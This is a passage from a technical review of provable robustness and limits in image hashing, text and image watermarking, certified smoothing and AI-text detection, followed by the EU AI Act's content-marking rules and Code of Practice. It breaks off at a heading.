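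Instead of hashing all eight orientations of a picture, software can turn the picture to a standard orientation and hash it once. For example, it could rotate the picture until the brightest quarter is at the top left, then flip it along the diagonal if the bottom left is brighter than the top right. All eight rotated and mirrored versions then end up the same. This method can fail when two quarters are almost equally bright. If their average brightnesses are 120.1 and 120.0, light compression can reverse their order. The software then turns the copy a different way, and the hash changes completely. Hashing all eight orientations avoids this problem.

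A system that is invariant to one kind of edit isn't necessarily invariant to others. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) makes a neural network less sensitive to shifts by averaging each feature over the whole picture. The average doesn't depend on where the feature appears. The change did not significantly help with rotation or scaling.

### Why cropping and compression allow only tolerance

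If a detector's output never changes when a picture is cropped, it must give the same output for every picture, so it can't recognise anything. Any two pictures, A and B, can be placed side by side to make one wide picture. One crop of the wide picture leaves A and another leaves B, so all three must get the same output.

Exact invariance to small crops also fails, because it would force the same output for completely different images. Suppose a frame 100 pixels wide covers part of a long panorama. Widening it by five pixels on the right and then cropping five pixels from the left moves it five pixels to the right. The old and new frames are both crops of the wider one, and each crop removes less than 5%, so the output must stay the same. After 20 rounds, the frame shows a completely different part of the panorama but must still produce the original output.

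Compression leads to the same problem because it rounds values. A detector can be invariant to one rounding rule if it first applies that rule to every picture, but uploads arrive with many compression settings. Rounding a brightness of 5 to the nearest multiple of 3 gives 6, while rounding it to the nearest multiple of 4 gives 4. A detector that ignored both roundings would have to treat 4, 5 and 6 alike, and repeating the argument shows that it would have to treat every brightness alike.

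Tolerance avoids this collapse because two hashes that both match a third may not match each other. If hash A is 25 bits from B and B is 25 bits from C, both pairs match at a threshold of 30 bits, but A and C may be 50 bits apart and fail to match. Flips and quarter turns also avoid it, because any sequence of them produces at most eight versions of a picture.

### Codes that survive changed words

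A watermark designer can build redundancy into the signal with an error-correcting code, which turns a message into a longer string, the codeword. A receiver can recover the message from the codeword even if some symbols have changed. Ordinary codes are a poor fit for watermarks because their redundancy creates patterns that outsiders could notice. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced codes whose redundancy is visible only to someone with the key. Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish the codewords from random bits.

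A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its tokens. The watermarking program replaces those numbers with a codeword. Suppose, for simplicity, that each token is a single bit. When 0 and 1 are equally likely under the model, it outputs the next bit of the codeword, but when 1 is almost certain, it nearly always outputs 1 regardless of the codeword. The text is therefore an imperfect copy of the codeword even before anyone edits it. Because the codeword looks random, no efficient test can distinguish the marked text from the model's usual output or detect a loss of quality.

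The key is a list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions in the codeword whose bits add up to an even number unless something has changed them. An unrelated text passes about half the checks by chance. If a share p of the bits has flipped at random, a check on t positions passes with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ.

A check on three positions still holds 61% of the time when a fifth of the bits have flipped, but only 50.4% of the time when two-fifths have. Reaching the z score of 4 used earlier for green words would take about 340 independent checks in the first case and 250,000 in the second. A guarantee that holds at high error rates can therefore still be useless for a short text.

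Christ and Gunn prove that a suitable code exists for any substitution rate below one half. No binary code could survive a higher rate, because flipping half the bits at random erases all information about the original. Their text watermark survives random substitutions up to the same limit. If the text has few repeated words, it also survives random deletion of any fixed share of the tokens below 100%. Cropping does not remove the watermark if enough unpredictable text remains.

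These results depend on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers have long studied, in which an attacker tries to distinguish noisy codewords from random bits. The proof assumes either that this problem is hard even for attackers with a great deal of computing power, or that it and a related problem, planted XOR, are both hard for attackers with ordinary computing power.

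Christ and Gunn also quantify the trade-off between robustness and secrecy in simpler watermarks, which seed each choice from the preceding text. In their example, a mark that uses the ℓ preceding bits withstands an error rate well below 1/ℓ, and repeated patterns appear after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) outputs.

### Codes that survive insertions and deletions

Parity checks depend on position. If someone inserts a token at the start, a check on positions 4, 19 and 52 will test a different three bits. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single insertion or deletion can shift the entire codeword, so it can break a check without occurring at any of the positions the check tests.

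The table compares four constructions. A "fixed share" of edits means a percentage that stays the same as the text gets longer, though none of the proofs guarantees a particular figure such as 10%.

| Construction | Edits survived | Symbols | Assumption for secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christ and Gunn, 2024 | Any substitution rate below half; random deletions | Binary | Learning parity with noise, in a strong form or with planted XOR |
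| Golowich and Moitra, 2024 | A fixed share of any insertions, deletions and substitutions | Large alphabet | Local weak pseudorandom functions |
| Christ and colleagues, 2025 | A fixed share of any edits, even by someone with the key | Binary | Permuted codes conjecture |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | A share that shrinks as the text grows | Binary | Same as Christ and Gunn |

*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) describes a watermark in which each symbol stands for a position in a hidden codeword. The detector can identify these positions without relying on the order of the symbols in the text, so an insertion adds one misleading symbol but leaves the others intact. The method needs an alphabet that grows with the desired level of security, and each token must be fairly unpredictable relative to the size of that alphabet. Golowich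 and Moitra suggest treating groups of tokens as single symbols where the vocabulary is too small.

They argue that a useful proof must cover edits to a fixed share of the words, because someone could replace 5% of them with synonyms without much harm to the text. They have in mind people improving a news article or a student with an essay due soon, since a determined attacker could train a separate model without a watermark.

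The need for unpredictable tokens is a serious practical weakness. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) puts the unpredictability of realistic text at only about one bit per word, too little for a code with a large alphabet. The paper's binary code works with any fixed amount of unpredictability per token and survives a fixed share of edits chosen by an attacker who has the detection key and unlimited computing power.

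Christ and colleagues note that this last property of their scheme would let anyone verify a mark without making it easier to remove. With the earlier codes, someone who knows the key can find small changes that remove the mark, so the operator has to keep the detector private. A public key might still help forgers put the mark on other text, and preventing that requires a separate construction.

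Christ and colleagues observe that the most robust setting of one published image watermark used parity checks on only three positions. An attacker with enough marked pictures could recover the secret key by trying every set of three positions.

One drawback of the new guarantee is that its secrecy depends on the permuted codes conjecture. Under this conjecture, codewords look random after the program has shuffled their positions, relabelled their symbols and added noise. Christ and colleagues derive it from an older conjecture about "permuted puzzles", and point out that the permuted codes conjecture fails in general if any one of the three steps is missing. Both conjectures are recent, so cryptographers have had less time to attack them than to attack learning parity with noise.

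The other drawback is that the proof may cover few edits. The guaranteed share is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the unpredictability per token, so halving the unpredictability makes that share about 128 times smaller. Factual answers and code would have the least protection.

Huang and colleagues use better-established assumptions and obtain a code with a public encoding key, so many parties can add marks that only the holder of a secret key can read. Their encoder copies a string with random repetitions so that two slightly shifted strings can realign. With constant probability, this turns k insertions and deletions into at most about k² substitutions, which an ordinary pseudorandom code can handle. The squaring limits how many edits the code is guaranteed to tolerate. If that number grew with the square root of the length, for example, it would be 1% of a 10,000-bit string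 but only 0.1% of a million-bit string.

All these proofs count edits to symbols, so the guarantees fit light editing and do not cover a thorough paraphrase or a translation.

### Guarantees from added noise

Hashes, watermark decoders and classifiers based on neural networks are usually too complicated to analyse directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get around this by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and running the network on each. The smoothed classifier gives whichever answer comes up most often. If the commonest answer has probability p₁, the runner-up has probability p₂ and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change to the picture smaller than

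R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The guarantee that *Double Down on Defense* gives for hashes is the version of this formula with only two possible answers.

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is 1.16. In the worst case, a change of size 1 lowers the winning answer's share from 99% to 63%, and a change of size 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

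A change of size 1 could take one pixel value from black to white or shift 1,000 of them by about 3% of the full range. Mirroring is far larger. A 256 × 256 colour picture has 196,608 pixel values, and if mirroring changes each by 0.2, the total change is

0.2 · √196,608 ≈ 89,

about 76 times the guaranteed radius. Covering it with the same probabilities would need noise with a standard deviation of about 38, when the whole range from black to white is only 1. No network could recognise anything through that.

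Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter show that no proof can certify a larger radius without more information about the classifier than these probabilities.

Even small radii reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method labelled 49% of pictures correctly with a guarantee of radius 0.5, and 12% with a guarantee of radius 3. The heavier noise needed for the larger radius also cut accuracy on unedited pictures from 67% to 44%.

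Software has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies gave the same answer, the radius certified with 99.9% confidence would be at most about 3.8σ.

### Certified watermarks and hashes

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies smoothing to the decoder of HiDDeN, an early neural watermark. The best version decodes many noisy copies of a picture and takes the median share of correct bits. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attacker may make a change of size 0.5, the attacker can push the median no lower than the 16th percentile of the results before the attack. If that percentile is above the detection threshold, no change of that size can remove the mark, even if the attacker knows the message and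 the whole decoder.

The same calculation gives a limit on forgery. An attacker can raise an unmarked picture's median no higher than the 84th percentile. If that percentile is below the threshold, a change of that size cannot make the picture appear marked. Few of the tests described earlier address both misses and forgeries in this way. Smoothing also made HiDDeN more robust against the known attacks that Jiang and colleagues tried, but the proof covers only small changes to pixel values.

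*A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) extends smoothing to text. Its detector converts the text to numbers, then repeatedly adds noise to them and takes the most common verdict. The resulting guarantee applies to distances between those numbers, and these distances do not translate simply into how many words an editor may change.

For hashes, *Double Down on Defense* reports certified radii with and without its DualShield defence. With DualShield, the average radius rose from 0.128 to 0.299 for one learned hash, C-PDQ, and from 0.297 to 0.299 for another, C-PDNA. The final figures are nearly identical, probably because most pictures had reached the ceiling set by the number of noisy copies. The true limits may therefore be somewhat higher, but they would still be far below 89.

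### Rotation and scaling

A certificate can measure an edit by its setting, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of by how much it changes the pixels. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees changes most of its pixels, but a single number describes the rotation. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to certify robustness to several common edits.

Brightness changes are among the easier edits to guarantee against. Raising brightness by 10% of the full range and then by 20% is the same as raising it once by 30%, ignoring pixels that reach pure white. The classifier can therefore vary the brightness at random instead of adding noise to each pixel, and nearly the same proof gives a range of brightness changes within which its output is guaranteed to stay the same. Contrast, Gaussian blur and shifts also combine in this way.

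Two small rotations don't produce quite the same picture as one large rotation, because the turned pixels rarely land exactly on the grid and the software has to blend neighbouring values. It is also impossible to check every angle, since there are infinitely many. Li and colleagues check a large sample of angles and calculate how much the picture could change between one and the next. If the pixel-by-pixel guarantee at the sampled angles is large enough to cover that change, the result holds for the whole range.

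The table shows their results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary classifier under the strongest attack they tried.

| Edit | Correct with a guarantee | Correct on unedited pictures | Ordinary classifier under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 70.0% | 72.2% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 51.6% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 72.6% | 46.2% |
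| Rotation of up to 30° either way | 30.4% | 46.2% | 37.0% |
| Scaling of up to 30% either way | 26.4% | 50.8% | 49.8% |

The method clearly helps with brightness and blur. For scaling it makes the classifier worse in practice, since under attack the ordinary classifier labelled 49.8% of pictures correctly and the certified one 36.4%. For rotation the two were almost equal. There is no proof that a better attack on the ordinary classifier won't be found, but to get such a proof an operator would have to accept many errors on unedited pictures, where the ordinary classifier scored 74.4%. Certifying one ImageNet picture also took about 200 to 2,000 seconds.

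Other methods give similar results. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certified rotations of up to 30 degrees for half the pictures in a restricted version of ImageNet. *GSmooth* (2022) handles a wider range of edits, including pixelation, but its guarantees for rotation and scaling cover slightly fewer pictures than Li and colleagues' guarantees do.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a program built to check software that recognises runways as an aircraft lands. The program calculates the highest and lowest value each pixel could take over a small range of angles, then follows those limits through the network. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, the guarantee is certain rather than just very likely, because the method uses no random sampling.

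On handwritten digits, the program certified 98 of 100 pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees, at 0.4 seconds each. An earlier program needed 211 seconds for the same result. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, it certified only 18 of 100 pictures for rotations of up to five degrees. The network had no special training for rotation, so better training might raise that figure.

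These experiments certify labels such as "goldfish", but a platform that matches hashes needs a guarantee about the distance between two pictures. The certified watermark and hashes described above still measure edits pixel by pixel. Extending the rotation method to them seems possible in principle, because a match is also a yes-or-no answer, but the extended method would have to keep false matches far rarer than a labelling experiment requires. Mirroring would have to be handled separately, because a picture can't be slightly mirrored and so there is no range of mirrorings to certify. A system could check all eight orientations and certify small tilts around each.

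### When invariance goes too far

A detector that ignores more changes will eventually ignore some that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between overly sensitive classifiers, which change their answer when the picture still shows the same thing, and overly invariant ones, which keep their answer when the picture now shows something else.

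No radius prevents both errors if the distance measure disagrees with human judgement. In one of their examples, a change of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A radius below 19 excludes some harmless changes, but a larger one requires the classifier to call the pineapple a goldfinch. The mirrored picture in the earlier calculation was 89 away from its original, so a radius large enough to include it could also include many pictures of other things.

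Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure of distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as perfect recognition. With such a measure, every picture of a goldfinch would be closer to every other goldfinch than to anything else, and likewise for all other subjects. A program could then label any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

One experiment used a classifier of handwritten digits with a proven accuracy of at least 87% when no pixel changed by more than 0.4. The researchers made changes within that limit that were meant to turn one digit into another, then asked 40 people what they saw. On 100 automatically altered digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was mathematically correct,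 but it assumed that changes within the limit would not turn one digit into another.

Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits, a simple test, because no other image task yet had classifiers with such strong guarantees. The argument about distance also applies to photographs, but the experiment does not show how often the problem would arise there. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the classifiers agree with people more often, but those with the strongest protection against pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one. This result favours choosing invariances for each kind of edit, as with the eight orientations, over enlarging a radius that treats all changes of the same size alike.

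The same error can inflate the guarantees for hashes. *Double Down on Defense* calculates its certified radius only for pairs that should match, so a hash that matched every picture with every other would have the largest possible radius. C-PDQ's certified radius was as good as C-PDNA's, but C-PDQ was extremely bad at distinguishing unrelated pictures, and it already had this fault before DualShield was added.

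Even invariance to the eight orientations makes some different images match. A rotated 6 becomes a 9, and a mirrored b becomes a d. Mirroring a photograph of a road accident makes a car appear on the other side of the road. A provenance service should still find the original photograph, but it also needs to tell the viewer that the copy is mirrored.

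## Proofs that no mark can survive every edit

Each guarantee so far covers only certain edits, such as flips, small changes to pixels or a limited share of altered words. Evaders can make other edits. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that, under two assumptions, no watermark can survive every edit that leaves the content as good as it was.

### What the theorem assumes

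Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the content's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, so the proven watermarks in the previous section are all weak in this sense. Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data or catching people who make little effort to evade detection.

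Quality here is a score for how well an output answers its prompt, whether or not it keeps the original meaning. A student who wants to hide that a chatbot wrote an essay only needs another essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase of the first.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can tell whether a changed version is at least as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long chain of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one. The attacker doesn't need the key or the detector, or even to know which watermark is in use. The theorem is meant for attackers whose models are weaker than the watermarked one, since anyone with an equally good unmarked model could use it to generate a new answer.

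### Why the mark fades

The proof treats the good answers to a prompt as points and joins two points if one small change can turn the first answer into the second. Making random changes, and rejecting any that lower the quality, is then a random walk between these points. After enough steps, it is impossible to tell from the current point where the walk started, just as it is impossible to tell the original order of a pack of cards after enough shuffles.

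The secret key played no part in the changes, so only the starting text carried the watermark. The final answer is therefore as unrelated to the key as a text by someone who had never seen the watermarked one, and a detector with a false-match rate of 1% will flag it about 1% of the time. A trustworthy detector must leave nearly all good answers unflagged, so the walk has plenty of unflagged answers to reach.

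If the false-match rate is ε, the basic theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2. If a detector has a 10% false-match rate, the attacker would remove the mark at least 45% of the time. The rate is halved because the basic theorem covers only outputs of at least median quality. If the second assumption also holds for lower-quality outputs, the success rate approaches 1 − ε.

Some prompts have only one acceptable answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. An attacker can't edit that answer and keep it acceptable, but there is also no way to watermark it, because a watermark depends on a choice between acceptable wordings.

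### Whether an attacker can judge quality

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption with the common idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They suggest that the watermarked model itself could grade the changed versions.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 795 edited texts that people had compared with the originals. As a judge, the watermarked model scored 67 out of 100 on a measure that combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77. Errors at this rate matter in a long chain of edits because each bad edit the judge approves becomes part of the text that the next edit changes.

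This objection may weaken with time. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better ones could make the attack work. A person can also act as the judge, which is impractical for thousands of product reviews but feasible for one important document.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that the assumption fails in principle for computer programs. Checking that a program does exactly what a prompt asked for is closely related to the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve. But that rules out only a checker that works for every program. An attacker has just one program to check, and can often run the same tests an honest user would. So the objection narrows the theorem but gives little protection to any particular program.

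### Whether good answers are connected

The second assumption is harder to test. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits. Many of the intermediate versions would mix the two stories incoherently, and a strict judge would reject them. Small edits may therefore be unable to turn some good answers into others without falling below the required quality along the way. Making larger edits or allowing a temporary drop in quality could overcome this in some cases.

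How much islands protect a watermark depends on which features of the text carry its signal. A green-list mark depends on individual words, so an island of essays that make the same argument will contain many marked and unmarked versions, and the walk can remove the mark without leaving the island. If the signal depended only on the argument, every essay on the island would carry it, and the attacker would have to reach a different island.

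*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes a watermark that is carried by the meaning of the output and works with any generator that can supply independent samples. It is designed to survive edits that preserve the content. This does not contradict the theorem, because Zhang and colleagues' attacker may change the content as long as the new answer is equally good. But someone who needs to keep a particular message could find a watermark in the meaning much harder to remove than one in the words.

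### What the process costs

The number of changes in the theorem grows with the mixing time, which is the number of steps before the walk's position barely depends on where it began. The mixing time can be long even when the answers are connected. If two equally large groups of answers are joined by a single route, and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of taking it, the walk will typically need about a million steps to cross.

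Harel-Canada and colleagues could not calculate mixing times for real text, so they checked whether edited texts still resembled their starting points. They asked AI models which of two possible originals each edited text came from. The first model chose correctly in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest. Some of these texts had been through 1,000 attempted edits.

Those walks had clearly not mixed. But an attacker doesn't need them to mix, because a text can lose its word-level watermark and still keep a recognisable plot or argument. In the same study, across three text watermarks and seven kinds of edit, the mark disappeared in 26% of cases on average, even though the originals remained identifiable. The estimate fell to 10% after people checked the quality of a sample.

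The success rates behind these averages range from zero for some combinations to 75% for one, or 49% after the quality check. Ten volunteers did the checking, and they saw at most 20 texts for each combination. The study counted a mark as removed only if its score fell to a level that about 2% of unmarked texts exceed. A platform that allows far fewer false matches would need a higher threshold, and more of the edited texts would fall below it.

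Removing a mark this way can also be slow. One program for rewriting whole documents took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take about six hours. Zhang and colleagues admit that their general method is inefficient, but that is little evidence that ordinary paraphrasing or methods aimed at particular watermarks are slow too.

### A limit on changed symbols

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove a limit that needs no judge of quality and no random walk. Suppose a watermark is a string of symbols from an alphabet of size q, and an editor replaces every symbol with a random one. Some replacements will match the original by chance, so the share that actually changes is about

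1 − 1/q.

This limit is three-quarters of the symbols for a four-letter alphabet and half for a binary string. Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes already reach the binary limit.

The edited string is completely random, so a detector that still finds the watermark in it must also find one in random strings that were never marked. No detector can therefore withstand this edit and keep false matches rare. For edits below the limit, Francati and colleagues construct a code that does both.

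The limit is somewhat relevant to ordinary edits. When Francati and colleagues cropped and resized pictures carrying a watermark based on pseudorandom codes, about half of the hidden bits came out wrong and the decoder could no longer find the mark. But a crop moves the parts of a picture without replacing them at random, so the signal may only be displaced, as with a mirrored picture and its PDQ hash. A decoder that first realigned the picture might find the mark again.

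### Detecting AI text without a mark

Neither theorem applies to classifiers, which use no secret key. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate limit for them. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. TV is 0 if the sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

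Suppose that all texts are either plain or ornate, and that AI writes plainly 60% of the time and people 50% of the time. TV is then 0.1. A detector that flags plain texts catches 60% of AI texts but also flags 50% of human ones. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that when AI and human texts are equally common, the lowest possible average error is

½(1 − TV),

or 45% in this example. A better algorithm can't reduce it, because the text doesn't contain the missing information.

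The same reasoning limits the detection rate at any threshold, which can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. Adding up this limit over all false-positive rates gives Sadasivan and colleagues' bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the measure called AUC earlier. If TV is 0.1, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than a coin toss. If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Only some pairs of sources reach the bound. The best detector for the plain and ornate texts scores only 0.55.

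If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI texts is 0.5, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of AI texts, even with an AUROC of 0.875. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The bound doesn't give the size of TV in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve, and their estimates did fall with model size for the GPT-2 family and for small networks trained on artificial text. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and newer chatbots are trained to be helpful as well as to imitate human writing, so the trend may not have continued. Detector results are better evidence for recent models, because TV must be at least the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Binoculars' results in Perrone and Romano's tests imply that TV is at least 0.93 for text written directly by a model, but only that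 it is at least 0.14 for human text that a model had rewritten.

TV also depends on whose writing the detector must distinguish from AI text. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Another study reported that detectors built for a standardised exam were near-perfect on essays for that exam. Both results can be true because human writing doesn't have a single distribution.

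A watermark can avoid the bound by adding a difference between AI and human text. The difference may be invisible without the key, but for a detector with the key, the total variation distance (TV) between the two can be close to 1. An edit that weakens the watermark also reduces this distance.

### More text as a remedy

The bound applies to a single observation. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply that a detector can often examine several, such as all the posts from one social media account. If the human and AI sources differ at all, a detector can tell them apart given enough independent samples.

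In the plain and ornate example, 100 AI posts contain 60 plain ones on average and 100 human posts contain 50, with a standard deviation of about five for both. A cut-off of 55 misclassifies roughly one account in six. With 400 posts, the averages are 240 and 200, the standard deviation is about ten, and the error rate falls to around 2%. In general, the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², so halving the total variation distance quadruples the number needed.

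The samples must provide new evidence. A hundred copies of one post are no more useful than one copy, and sentences about the same topic overlap somewhat. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent samples and find that more of them are needed. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) makes a similar calculation for AI text that is partly human-like. In its bound, a text that is half human-like must be about four times as long for the same confidence.

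Experiments support the general trend. Chakraborty and colleagues found that several detectors improved from near chance to an AUROC of about 0.9 as passages grew longer, and still improved with length after paraphrasing. Their result for a simple classifier looks too good. Giving it two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97, but a second independent sample should raise it only to about 0.81 if scores follow normal curves with equal spread. Something else probably helped, perhaps overlap between passages in the training and test pairs.

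A teacher with one short essay can't solve the problem by gathering more text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) compares this to verifying an author without earlier samples of that person's writing. Developers can generate as much AI text as they like but can't collect enough writing from every kind of student.

The argument that more samples make detection possible also assumes that the distance between human and AI text stays fixed as samples accumulate. If rewriting reduces the total variation distance (TV) from 0.1 to 0.01, the detector needs about 100 times as many samples. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that repeated rewriting can bring AI text arbitrarily close to a human style, at a speed that depends on how easily the rewrites move among the acceptable versions of the text. Their main result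 assumes that a single number captures how human writing differs from other acceptable versions, which is unlikely to be exactly true of real writing.

### How the proofs fit together

The guarantees for watermarks and the proofs against them can all be correct because they concern different sets of edits.

| Proof | Edits it covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christ and Gunn | Random substitutions, below half of the bits | A suitable mark survives |
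| Jiang and colleagues | Pixel changes below a certified size | The mark survives |
| Francati and colleagues | Random replacement of every symbol | No mark with rare false matches survives |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any chain of small changes that keeps the quality | Every mark fades, if both assumptions hold |

A negative proof shows that, for any mark, some edit removes it. If the mark was built to survive a given set of edits, and a positive proof shows that it does, the edit that removes it must lie outside that set.

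A chain of small edits can remove a watermark even if the watermark is guaranteed to survive each edit alone. Suppose a watermark of 1,000 bits survives random changes to just under 40% of them, and each edit replaces one randomly chosen bit with a random value. Each edit changes at most 0.1% of the bits, but the guarantee applies to the total difference from the original, which reaches 40% after about 1,600 edits. After 5,000 edits it reaches 49.7%, and the string is almost completely random. Small crops can accumulate in the same way, as in the panorama example.

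Recent proofs for image watermarks also hold only within limits. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) considers attackers who can add a change to a marked sample and run the detector on the result. It proves that the detector's outputs let them work out a secret transformation only up to an unknown rotation. The proof measures changes by their size, so mirroring poses the same problem for it as for the pixel-by-pixel certificates.

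*On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) examines marks in the hidden representation or starting noise of an image generator. To read such a mark, the detector has to run the generator backwards, which can amplify small changes to the picture. The more it amplifies them, the fewer edits the mark is guaranteed to survive. A lower false-match rate also reduces the number of guaranteed edits, because the recovered mark then has to be closer to the original. The paper's condition is sufficient for survival but not necessary, so a mark may still survive edits outside the guarantee, although the paper treats the limitation as fundamental.

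## What tracing rules require and what the evidence allows

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI in the European Union to put a machine-readable mark in its output and make sure that others can detect the output as AI-made. The rule covers systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text. The marks and detectors must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

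A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Jarovsky, in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), reports that Poland opened the EU's first national AI enforcement office on 28 October, while officials were still drafting common technical standards for marks and detectors.

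The European Commission (2026) interprets the duty in guidelines dated 20 July. A mark complies only if a detector is available, so a company can no longer keep its detector for internal use only, as OpenAI did with Sora's watermark in 2025. The guidelines exempt source code, single words, captions and minor changes to existing content, such as grammar correction, compression, slight cropping and AI translation of text.

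The translation exemption leaves a gap when, for example, one model writes an article in English and a separate tool translates it into Turkish. The Turkish version keeps almost nothing of the first model's watermark, and the tool's provider has no duty to add another. Some providers will mark translations anyway, as Anthropic does.

### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, turns these general requirements into specific measures. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission and a board of member states have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply, while other providers must show this another way. A list kept by the European Commission (2026) showed 103 signatories to the providers' section on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image generator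 Midjourney and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

Signatories must apply both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio, video, and text inside files such as PDFs. Free-form text, such as a chatbot answer pasted into an email, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories must apply when the text is longer than 200 tokens.

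Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports how the Code's drafters settled on a minimum length of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the limit with major providers. The limit therefore protects text quality and gives little indication of whether a mark can be detected. In the earlier worked example, an average marked text needed 178 tokens to reach the detector's threshold before editing and about 2,000 after a paraphrase. Many texts just over the limit will carry a mark that no detector can find once someone paraphrases them.

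Logging and fingerprinting are optional extras that can't replace the required layers. Logging therefore ranks below watermarking, although it worked at least as well against software paraphrase in laboratory tests. The *Code of Practice* gives privacy, cost and scale as reasons for caution. A provider that keeps a log may record only outputs, and must give users control over what it stores and for how long.

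Detectors must be free to use, with an exception for heavy use of small providers' services. If the public may see the content, it must also have access to the detector. For free-form text, however, signatories may limit access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational institutions, because the results may mislead. This restriction must end once better detectors become standard.

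Someone who finds an unfamiliar picture won't know whose watermark detector to try, so signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could, for instance, use a shared service or put a public "signpost" in the content that names the right detector. If a shared service ran 100 independent detectors on every file, each with a false-match rate of 0.1%, about 10% of unmarked files would match at least one. A signpost would avoid most of these checks, but because it is public, it might also be easier to remove or forge.

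### Measure 3.3

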